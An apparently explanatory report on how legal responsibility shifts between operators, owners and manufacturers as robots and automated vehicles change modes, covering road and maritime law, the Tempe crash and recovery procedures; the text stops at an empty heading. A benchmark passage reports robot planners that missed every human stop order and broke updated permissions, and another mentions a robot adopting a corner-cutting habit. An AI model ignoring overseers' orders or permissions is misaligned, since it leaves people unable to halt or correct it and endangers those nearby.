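When the owner of a home robot ends a remote session, control passes from the operator back to the software. If the robot then drops a pan on somebody's foot, the operator, the owner and the manufacturer can each argue that one of the others is responsible. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes during operation. They knew of few, if any, studies that connect such changes with responsibility.

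Lawmakers have assigned responsibility differently. In British road law, who is responsible for driving depends on the mode, while at sea the ship's master remains responsible in every mode.

### Criminal, civil and regulatory responsibility

The answer also depends on what kind of responsibility is at stake.

| Kind | Question | Typical consequence | Does it require fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | May the state punish this person or company? | Fine, probation or prison | Usually |
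| Civil | Who compensates the injured person? | Damages, often paid by an insurer | Sometimes; some rules make an owner or manufacturer pay regardless |
| Regulatory | Who may sell or operate the robot, and on what conditions? | Recall, penalty or loss of a permit | Often a breach of the conditions is enough |

After its accident in San Francisco, Cruise faced a permit suspension and reportedly paid the pedestrian compensation for what the car had done. In November 2024, it also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators.

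### Should responsibility follow control?

The argument for tying responsibility to the operating mode has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A party can fairly answer only for what it can influence.
2. The operating mode shows who can influence the robot.
3. The mode should therefore determine who is responsible.

The first premise is stronger for punishment than for compensation. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi cannot stop it running a red light, so fining the passenger would be unfair and would prevent nothing. But many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous thing pay compensation for the harm it causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong, because the owner benefits from it and can insure it.

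The second premise is only partly true. The mode shows who can command the robot now, but not who influenced it earlier, such as the engineer who set a braking threshold or the manager who halved the number of supervisors. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the mode should determine who answers for the robot's conduct at that moment. It does not justify releasing the engineer or the manager from responsibility.

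A person's authority on paper can also exceed what that person is able to do. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. Earlier work by Flemisch's group on highly automated cars had already produced a consistency rule: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. For party i in mode m, the rule is:

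responsibilityᵢ(m) ≤ authorityᵢ(m) ≤ abilityᵢ(m)

Each term is a share of the task of controlling the robot. The shares are seldom exact numbers, but even rough estimates can help identify a bad arrangement. Suppose one technician supervises ten hospital robots and can attend to only one at a time. If all ten need help at once, each gets about 10% of the attention it needs. A contract that makes the technician fully responsible for all ten breaks the rule. The hospital could hire more staff, make the robots wait safely in a queue, or accept responsibility for harm that occurs while they wait.

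The group knowingly broke its own rule in one design. Its test cars could take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react, but the driver kept the right to override them, as the law required. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the general principle behind such laws, arguing that whether a human should have final authority over automation depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited.

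### Britain: responsibility moves with the mode

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British government must specify a mode of operation for each self-driving feature it authorises. The mode is either "user-in-charge", in which a person sits in a position to take control, or "no-user-in-charge", in which the vehicle needs no such person. The government must also specify how people switch each feature on and off, so that anyone examining a journey can tell which feature was on at a given moment.

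Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection normally lasts until the end of the "transition period", the time the user has to take over after the car requests it.

| Situation | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| A person is driving | The driver |
| A user-in-charge feature is driving | The company behind the system; the user is immune from driving offences |
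| The car has requested a takeover and the transition period is running | As above |
| The transition period has ended and nobody has taken over | The user, unless the car fails to deal safely with the missed takeover |
| A no-user-in-charge feature is driving | The company behind the system; a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems |

A user with this immunity must still be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat, as the Department for Transport explains in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence. The user also remains liable for unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, and tampering with it so that the feature works outside its authorised area.

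A user who climbs into the back seat appears to lose the immunity, which protects only somebody in a position to take control. The law still treats that person as the driver until someone else takes over or the feature disengages.

The company behind the system is the "authorised self-driving entity", and every authorised vehicle must have one at all times. The company must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The government may suspend the authorisation if a vehicle commits a single traffic infraction. In many cases a regulatory penalty replaces a criminal one, because the user's offence does not automatically pass to the company.

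The licensed operator is responsible for the duties that remain when nobody is in charge on board, such as arranging repairs or helping a sick passenger, even if it pays a contractor to carry them out. These duties may be harder to fulfil than the driving. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) records that the committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. A taxi driver can intervene or drive to a hospital, and passengers in a driverless vehicle lose that help unless the operator replaces it.

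The British model places responsibility for driving on the company, which is best able to improve it because it can change the software in every car, while a user can correct at most one journey. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, similarly opposes transferring responsibility to users while an automated system is driving.

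The model works only if people know which mode they are in. A driver who mistakes an assistance system for a self-driving one may stop watching the road even though they have no immunity. From January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle in Britain unless the government has authorised it or listed it as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

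Nobody can claim the new immunity yet because the government has not opened the authorisation scheme. It must first bring a statement of safety principles into effect, and its consultation on a draft closed in September 2026. The draft, published in *Automated vehicles* (2026), would require vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it leaves the handover to a user-in-charge to other rules. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Rules on permits for driverless passenger services have been in force since May 2026. The government grants these permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

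### Germany: a supervisor and a keeper

German law separates the duty to supervise a vehicle from the duty to pay for the harm it causes. According to the German patent office (DPMA), under a 2017 reform a person using an automated driving function was still the vehicle's operator and had to take control when the system requested it or when doing so seemed necessary. A 2021 law allowed vehicles with no driver on board to operate in approved areas if each had a technical supervisor.

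This supervisor must be a natural person, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), so a company cannot fill the role in its own name. The Library of Congress (2021) reports that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or enable a driving manoeuvre from outside. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* describes a duty to monitor the vehicle and deactivate it when difficulties arise. These powers resemble remote assistance more than remote driving, because the vehicle steers itself.

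Most of the other duties belong to the vehicle's registered keeper. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law focuses on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The law therefore suits fleet operators better than somebody who wants a driverless family car.

The keeper is also liable for damage regardless of fault. The law firm Ashurst explains that this remains true when an automated system is in use, while a driver is liable only if at fault. A 2026 briefing for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes the technical supervisor as a new party that can be held liable. The keeper must insure the supervisor as well as the vehicle.

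A pedestrian hit by a German car can therefore claim against the keeper without first finding out which mode the car was in. This is a big advantage, because the company usually holds the data and the pedestrian may be too badly hurt to investigate. Britain has a similar arrangement through insurance. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

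In practice, insurers may not pursue that recovery. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles*, a study of the German system, finds several barriers to shifting costs from owners to manufacturers. Insurers may lack the engineering knowledge to prove a defect. They also have a commercial reason not to pursue manufacturers, since routinely passing costs to them would shrink the market for motor insurance. If insurers don't recover these costs, owners pay for defective software through their premiums, and manufacturers have less reason to fix it.

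### The master who is always responsible

IMO's MASS Code allows the responsible master to work on board or in a remote centre, but if anybody is on board, the master should be there too. An owner who sends a repair technician to an uncrewed ship may therefore have to send a master as well, and transfer command from shore to the ship. The company's safety procedures should also preserve the master's overriding authority.

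Constant responsibility is simple because a port, a coastguard or another ship can always address the same person without first working out which mode was active. The master also has a reason to look into trouble early, since a change of mode will not make somebody else responsible for it.

Having a human master also preserves older legal duties. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require masters to help people in danger at sea, and a ship with no master would have nobody to perform this duty. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, raises a similar concern about pollution. The convention defines pollution as something humans do, so a spill caused by software alone might fall outside the definition. Since the convention also covers pollution that people cause indirectly, a court would probably treat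 the decision to operate the ship as a human cause, but a responsible master makes it easier to connect the spill to a person.

The main legal criticism is that appointing a master does not give them the means to do the job. Da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap". A master needs accurate and understandable information, enough time to act on it, clear lines of authority, and records that show afterwards whether intervention was possible. Each of these depends on other parties. The software company determines what appears on the screen, the network determines how late it arrives, and the shipowner decides how many ships one centre controls.

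Rescue at sea shows how serious the gap could be. A master ashore may see a person in the water and order the ship to turn, but the ship also needs equipment that can lift the person out without a crew. Under IMO's Code, the ship should carry such equipment. If it fails, the master still has a duty to attempt the rescue but cannot complete it.

Da Luz proposes using the Code's experience-building phase to test transfers of command between centres, weak connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override software under time pressure. Failed interventions would be more informative than uneventful voyages because they show where a master's authority fails in practice. The proposal is sound, and the consistency rule can be used to score these tests. If masters repeatedly fail to regain control in time, their responsibility exceeds their ability.

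Friedman sees a deeper contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring a human to oversee it. Her analysis used a draft of the Code, and the contradiction is smaller in the adopted text, where "autonomous" describes equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine its actions without human intervention. A person can watch such equipment and intervene only when those conditions no longer hold. The difficulty is practical, because that person must stay ready for weeks.

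The Code also does not determine who pays compensation or who may be prosecuted. Under the Code, companies that develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms for accountability, but national law determines their liability. "Responsible" in the Code therefore means having the duty to operate the ship safely. A prosecutor could still start with the person named in the document, because it names no one else.

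### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is usually the last person who could have acted and the easiest to identify, even if they had little real control.

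One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious errors and stalled the aircraft. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when their instruments were unreliable. Blaming only the pilots does not change the design of that handover.

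The British immunity protects users while the car drives itself. A user who has a stroke after the car requests a takeover loses the immunity at the end of the transition period, just like one who ignores the warning, and would then have to rely on general defences in criminal law. In Germany, compulsory insurance protects the technical supervisor against claims for money but not against prosecution.

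The idea can also wrongly excuse operators who had ample time, clear information and working controls but still failed to act. To decide whether an operator is at fault, an investigator can ask whether an attentive person in the same position, with the same information, could have prevented the harm. If so, the operator bears some responsibility, and the investigator should then ask how far the company made inattention likely. Otherwise, blaming the operator is unjustified.

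### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that blame falls on the wrong person, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it may fall on nobody. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so neither can fairly be blamed, and the machine cannot take the blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

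Sven Nyholm replied in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots usually collaborate with humans who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or change them. He argued that those humans should be held responsible, much as the leader of a team is. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

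*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, is the most useful reply for robots with several modes. It divides the problem into four questions: who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, who answers to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. An organization can close some of these gaps without closing the others. For example, a hospital may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame for a robot's new habit of cutting corners, but it can still appoint somebody to explain the habit and stop it.

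Matthias's argument also depends on harm that nobody could have foreseen, but the best-documented accidents were foreseeable. Engineers could have used ordinary methods to find both the Cruise car's map error and its weakness in judging impacts. Even when a company cannot predict a specific action, it can know that its robot will sometimes act unpredictably, and it chooses whether to let the robot work near people. In rare cases nobody can fairly be blamed, but that is a poor reason to leave victims without compensation.

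### Makers and defective products

A manufacturer's engineers influence the robot in every mode. They decide how fast it moves in normal operation, which faults trigger a fallback state and how much warning a person gets before having to take over. If responsibility passed entirely to whoever controls the robot in the current mode, the manufacturer could reduce its share by designing a system that hands control to a human just before every crash.

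The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, prevents this in civil law. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product. A manufacturer that still controls the software remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

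None of these conditions depends on who was in command. Suppose a porter is driving the hospital robot by joystick, in takeover mode, when its brakes fail and it breaks a visitor's ankle. If the brakes were defective, the manufacturer is liable even though the porter was in direct control. If the porter also drove carelessly, the manufacturer still owes the visitor full compensation but may try to recover part of it from the porter or the hospital.

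The mode can still matter as evidence. A takeover warning that gives people only two seconds to take over may be a defect. If a porter muted the protective sensors against clear instructions, that may be the sole cause of the accident. Technical complexity can make a defect hard to prove, so the directive allows courts to order a company to disclose evidence and to presume a defect if the company refuses.

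The directive also answers much of Matthias's argument, at least for compensation. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive compensates only natural persons, so if a robot crushes a warehouse company's stock, the company must rely on its contract or on other law.

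These duties supplement the basic model in both British and maritime law. Britain moves responsibility for driving between the user and a company, but the company's duty to keep the system safe continues throughout. The IMO keeps the master responsible in every mode, but separately expects software companies to be accountable. The better design makes a person or company answerable for the robot's conduct in each mode, and gives the manufacturer and the operating company duties that continue through all of them.

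### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known pedestrian death in a collision with an automated test car. The automated system was driving, and Uber employed a human operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times are measured from the impact.

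| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle; it later changes the classification several times |
| −1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay before reacting |
| −0.2 | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
| −0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
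| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 | The operator brakes |

Each new classification made the software discard the history it needed to predict Herzberg's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking after false alarms. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 27 km/h, not counting the time its brakes needed to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

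The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one some months earlier. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

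Uber and the operator faced different legal consequences. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

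The operator would not have had immunity under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Monitoring was her job, so she would have counted as an ordinary driver. A rule that kept one person responsible in every mode would probably have made her responsible too, since she was the only person in the car.

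She is only partly an example of Elish's crumple zone. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so she had real control and failed to use it. But she had no authority over the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the missing second operator, and people predictably stop paying attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails. Punishing her alone did nothing about these decisions. If the law had required Uber to name a senior manager with continuing responsibility for the safety of its test fleet, that person would have had the authority to reverse them. Constant responsibility is therefore most useful when it is assigned to somebody who controls design and staffing.

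### Two seconds after a handover

Suppose a car with a user-in-charge is travelling at 100 km/h. It requests a takeover, and the user accepts when a stationary lorry is 56 m ahead, two seconds away. If the driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car still hits the lorry at about 65 km/h, just over two seconds after the driver took control. Anyone relying on a record that shows only the mode at the moment of impact would hold the driver responsible.

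The British Act avoids that mistake by asking what caused the offence.

| What happened | Is the driver immune from driving offences? |
|---|---|
| The car handed over too late, and the driver braked as well as could be expected | Yes |
| The car handed over in good time on a clear road, and the driver swerved carelessly | No |
| The car handed over too late, and the driver's carelessness also contributed | No |

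In the third case, even a small contribution from the driver removes the driver's immunity entirely. Civil law can divide the cost, for example 80% to the manufacturer and 20% to the driver, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit. The court could take the car's part into account when sentencing.

The standard is what people could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Courts have yet to decide whether those circumstances include the driver having been lawfully watching a film ten seconds earlier. Courts should take this into account, because drivers in simulators needed more than half a minute to steer steadily after a takeover. Otherwise, courts would judge drivers as if they had been watching the road, even though the law allowed them not to.

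In Germany, the lorry's owner could claim from the car's keeper before any of these questions were settled, and the driver would be liable only if at fault. At sea, a master who has supervised the ship throughout is responsible both before and after taking over from the software. If command is passing between two masters, the outgoing one should remain responsible until the incoming one understands the situation. This shows who is responsible, but not whether that person could have prevented the collision.

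The burden of proof may matter more than any of these rules. A British driver who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and, normally, that the transition period had not ended. A difference of two seconds can decide both points, and the driver does not control the log that holds the evidence.

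## Recovery and return to service

Recovery is everything people and software do from when a robot leaves normal operation until it is allowed to work again. It consists of six duties, which usually fall to different people: protecting people, securing the load and the robot, telling the responsible person, moving the robot, finding the cause, and authorising the restart.

### Who holds each duty

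| Duty | Factory floor | Road (driverless taxi) | Sea (autonomous ship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Whoever is nearest, then the shift supervisor | The car and its remote staff, then police, firefighters or paramedics | The master |
| Secure the load and the robot | A trained operator | The car, then remote staff | The master, through crew or remote operators |
| Tell the responsible person | The robot, or the first person to notice | The car alerts remote staff, who call the emergency services | The ship alerts its crew and remote operators; the master should receive alerts at all times |
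| Move the robot | A maintenance technician | The company's roadside crew or a towing firm, and sometimes a police officer | The master, who may need a tug |
| Find the cause | Maintenance staff, then the manufacturer | The company's engineers | Qualified and authorised persons, on board or remote |
| Authorise the restart | A person named by the employer | The company, and the regulator if it has suspended the permit | The master, and a surveyor for the flag state after major repairs |

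Each factory employer assigns these duties, so the factory column shows only a common arrangement. At sea, any duty that nobody else holds falls to the master. The road is the hardest case because the company's staff may be many miles away while strangers stand next to the car.

The responsible person can be notified at once, but the robot must not move until somebody has checked for people in danger. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved before anyone had made that check. Each duty also needs a deadline and a substitute who acts if the first person doesn't. If recovery depends on six people who each act promptly 95% of the time, independently of one another, all six will act promptly only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

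### Fallback response at sea

The IMO's MASS Code treats recovery as part of the fallback response, which covers how a ship enters a predefined fallback state, remains there safely and leaves it. The owner should define all three in advance, in a testable form.

The hypothetical cargo ship that has lost its camera and radar enters its fallback state by slowing down, warning other traffic and alerting its operators. If holding position uses 5 tonnes of fuel a day and the ship has 20 tonnes to spare, help must arrive within four days. Somebody must then repair a sensor and confirm that it works before the master resumes the voyage.

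A ship without a crew is harder to hold in place and recover. On an ordinary ship, sailors can drop the anchor and pass a line to a tug. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should be able to anchor automatically or on a remote command during a fallback state, and to deploy its emergency towing gear in the same way if nothing else is fast enough.

The form that accompanies the ship's safety certificate has columns for the conditions that trigger each fallback state and for the response, but none for the conditions that end the state or for who may end it. An owner can include this information under "response", but may describe only how the ship will stop.

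### Why a reset must not restart the robot

Resetting a stop removes a block on motion, while restarting sets the machine in motion. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine but only permit a restart.

A robot should not restart just because someone releases its stop button or its power returns. The person at the button may not see the whole machine. Suppose a technician is kneeling behind a conveyor at the far end of a 12 m robot cell when a colleague releases the stop button. If the release restarted the arm, the technician would have no warning. A separate start control, placed where the operator can see the entire cell, gives someone a second chance to notice the technician. The robot may also still have an unfinished order in its memory. A warehouse carrier that stopped on the way to bay 9 could set off again as soon as its power returned.

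In Heitmeyer's notation, motion should begin on @T(start pressed) WHEN (stop reset and area clear). The event occurs only if the start button was up before and is down now, so if somebody has taped the button down, resetting the stop does not start the machine. It would start the machine if the program checked only whether the button is down.

Protective stops can be an exception, because the EU rules let a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. A delivery robot, for example, may continue once a visitor has stepped aside. This is reasonable if the sensors cover the whole danger zone. A light beam across a doorway detects only that somebody has passed through, and that person may still be inside, so somebody has to look into the area and reset the stop by hand.

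### Who resets and who authorises

The person who resets the stop has to see the area around the robot, and the person who authorises the restart has to know why it stopped and whether the fault is gone. For example, a porter standing beside the hospital robot can confirm that nobody is near its wheels but can't tell whether its scanner works.

Separating the roles also protects the decision from pressure, since a supervisor with a lorry waiting at the loading bay has a reason to restart quickly. Under American workplace rules, each person who services a machine puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and normally only that person may remove it. The supervisor can't restore power while a lock remains. A similar IMO provision for ships should prevent anyone ashore and any software from starting machinery that a person on board is servicing.

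Having one person recover the robot and another check it takes longer than having one person do both, and a small site may have only one trained person at night. One person can reasonably do both jobs after someone bumps a stop button by accident, but after an injury or an unexplained fault it is worth waiting for a second person to check.

### Limits on automatic retries

Robots often recover from small failures by trying again. This takes little effort and frequently works, but each failed retry makes it more likely that the cause is persistent. Suppose that when a gripper fails to lift a box, the cause is temporary in 80% of cases, such as a bad angle, and each retry then works 70% of the time. In the other 20%, the box is stuck to the shelf and no retry works. After k failed retries, the chance that the cause is temporary is 0.8 × 0.3ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.3ᵏ + 0.2).

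| Failed retries so far | Chance that the cause is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% |
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |

After two or three failures, the robot should call somebody, because more pulling is likelier to tear the box than to lift it.

A robot needs a limit on total retries per hour or shift as well as a limit per task. With only a limit of three retries per box, a robot with a worn gripper could make 1,500 useless retries on 500 boxes in a day without exceeding it. Restarting the robot should not reset the hourly or shift count. After contact with a person, the robot should not retry automatically.

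### A benchmark for recovery

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested how robot software behaves when something goes wrong, including whether it recovers without breaking its rules. The study ran four planners (programs that choose a robot's next action) through 125 scenarios in a household simulator. In the 25 recovery scenarios, the simulator made a grasp fail, blocked a path or let a function time out. About 30% of these scenarios included a second fault.

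The recovery score combines four measures:

- how often the robot contained a failure locally;
- whether it asked for help at the right level;
- how seldom it broke rules while recovering;
- whether it kept to its rules when conditions worsened.

In 25 other scenarios, a human supervisor ordered the robot to stop or change its task.

| Planner | Recovery score | Tasks completed in recovery scenarios | Human orders detected |
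|---|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes actions, software rates their feasibility | 1.000 | 48% | 0% |
| Task completion only, with blind retries | 0.998 | 48% | 0% |
| Same planner with checks on permissions, faults and recovery | 0.997 | 44% | 100% |
| Language model writes control code | 1.000 | 48% | 56% |

Blind retrying scored marginally better than the planner with a limit on recovery. Qin and colleagues conclude that their scenarios did not test recovery hard enough, because a blind retry wasted effort but rarely broke a rule. They recommend chains of faults in which a bad retry breaks a rule. The score stayed near its maximum while the robots completed fewer than half of their tasks, so it reflects how orderly the recovery was, not whether it succeeded. None of the score's four parts covers who may authorise a restart.

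The planners differ much more in how they handle human orders. If a robot does not detect an order to stop, it can't be kept still while somebody looks for an injured person. Another set of scenarios changed the robot's software during a task, as a repair often does. The planner with checks detected every change, while the one built only for task completion detected 40% of them and broke the new permissions half the time. But Qin and colleagues wrote the rules that the planners had to follow, and two of the planners only imitate published systems.

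### The ARC fallback ladder

Eide and Holt of Wybe Labs, who proposed the staged stop for a robot lifting a patient, have also proposed a fixed recovery sequence. In September 2026 Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, set out a "fallback ladder" that a robot would have to follow after any exception:

1. Secure any objects it is holding.
2. Announce its status.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
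5. Wait for a human to intervene.

A robot that gets out of trouble by luck, without following the ladder, would lose marks for "fallback integrity". This is sensible, because the robot may not be lucky next time. The order of the steps is less convincing, because the robot moves before it notifies anyone and no step checks on people. After a collision, a robot following the ladder could repeat the Cruise accident. Notification should come first or run alongside the other steps, and the robot should withdraw only once it is known that nobody is underneath it.

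The proposal also grades incidents and attaches an automatic consequence to each grade.

| Grade | Incident | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A departure from procedure, with no injury | A log entry that counts against fallback integrity |
| S2 | A minor injury or a near miss | Automatic suspension |
| S3 | An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person | Automatic revocation and a compulsory report |

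Suspension removes one robot's permission to do one class of task at one site, and automatically lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. Automatic suspension takes the decision away from a manager who wants the robot back at work. But somebody still has to grade the incident and may grade it wrongly, as Cruise's remote staff did when they initially classed a serious accident as minor. Suspending a robot for every near miss also gives staff a reason not to report near misses.

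To earn a higher level of autonomy, a robot would first have to work under supervision. For a robot that works near people in a care home but does not physically assist them, Eide and Holt propose four thresholds:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site;
- no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, counting those the robot's behaviour caused;
- fallback integrity of at least 98%;
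- no unresolved incident of grade S2 or higher.

Over 400 hours, the second threshold allows one intervention. If interventions occur at random, a robot that averages 0.25 per 100 hours passes 74% of the time, and one that averages twice as many passes 41% of the time. Even with no interventions, it would take about 1,200 hours to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours.

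The thresholds can also conflict. The ladder ends with human intervention, so a robot that correctly asks for help twice in 400 hours could fail the second threshold for following the ladder. The count should leave out help that the robot properly requested.

Eide and Holt call the thresholds "informed governance proposals" and say nobody has validated them empirically. Their company designed the certification and authorisation schemes the proposal recommends, so it has an interest in their adoption.

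### When emergency crews do the recovery

All these schemes assume that the responsible person can reach the robot. On a public road, a firefighter often gets there first. While one member of a four-person fire crew deals with a stalled driverless taxi, only three are left for the emergency. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Transport Topics (2026) that emergency responders do not bring extra staff to handle cars.

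On 8 July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A human driver who obstructs an emergency crew can face a fine or jail.

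In its letter, NHTSA told developers to start work immediately on keeping their vehicles from interfering with first responders, and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It set no deadline for finishing the repair and no specific penalty, though it said it would keep using its enforcement powers. Some coverage made the letter sound stricter. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported that developers had until the end of July to fix the problem.

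The letter named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local reports that in late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

### California's time limits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). During the power cut of December 2025, a San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes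 on Waymo's hotline.

Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Companies have two minutes to direct their cars out, and those that fail to comply can have their permits restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must report an incident to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incident is serious enough for "priority review", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

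An order to leave a zone won't move a car that has stopped in a fallback state, so the rules also require companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override. This is simple while cars have steering wheels, but federal proposals could allow cars without steering wheels or pedals, according to Silicon Canals. Firefighters would need another way to move those cars.

### Texas and the threshold of serious injury

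Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The requirement comes from the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025). Each company must give the state a plan that explains to emergency crews how to contact a support specialist, recognise whether the vehicle is driving itself, and remove and tow it safely. The specialist must be available whenever the vehicle is operating, but the law sets no time limit for an answer.

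A written plan helps only if crews know it. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute studied how emergency crews deal with automated vehicles and found gaps in knowledge and policy. Its work led to a guide for these crews.

After an automated car obstructs an emergency crew, Texas state officials may act only if the vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury, according to TxDMV's guidance for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). A car that delays an ambulance might meet that test, but one that only forces a fire engine to detour probably would not. Police can still enforce ordinary traffic law.

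The law also lets officials suspend a company immediately if it fails to update its documents, but if its vehicle endangers the public, they must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem.

### Sleeping passengers

Emergency crews also respond to driverless taxis that have not malfunctioned. When a passenger stays motionless at the end of a trip, remote staff may be unable to tell whether the person is asleep or has overdosed. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport agencies told state regulators about three 911 calls in which Cruise's staff had reported an unresponsive passenger. Each passenger turned out to be asleep.

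A human taxi driver would wake a sleeping passenger with a tap on the knee. The company needs another way to wake passengers without sending an ambulance. Suppose that of every 100 passengers who do not respond to the car's first message, one is seriously ill and the rest are asleep. If remote staff call 911 every time, they make 99 needless calls for each necessary one. If they first use a loud alarm and flashing cabin lights, and these wake 95 of the 99 sleepers within a minute, staff make only four needless calls.

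A minute's delay could be fatal to someone whose heart has stopped, so staff should call emergency services at once if the passenger is not breathing normally. If the passenger stirs but won't get out, the company can send its own roadside worker.

### Returning a fleet to service

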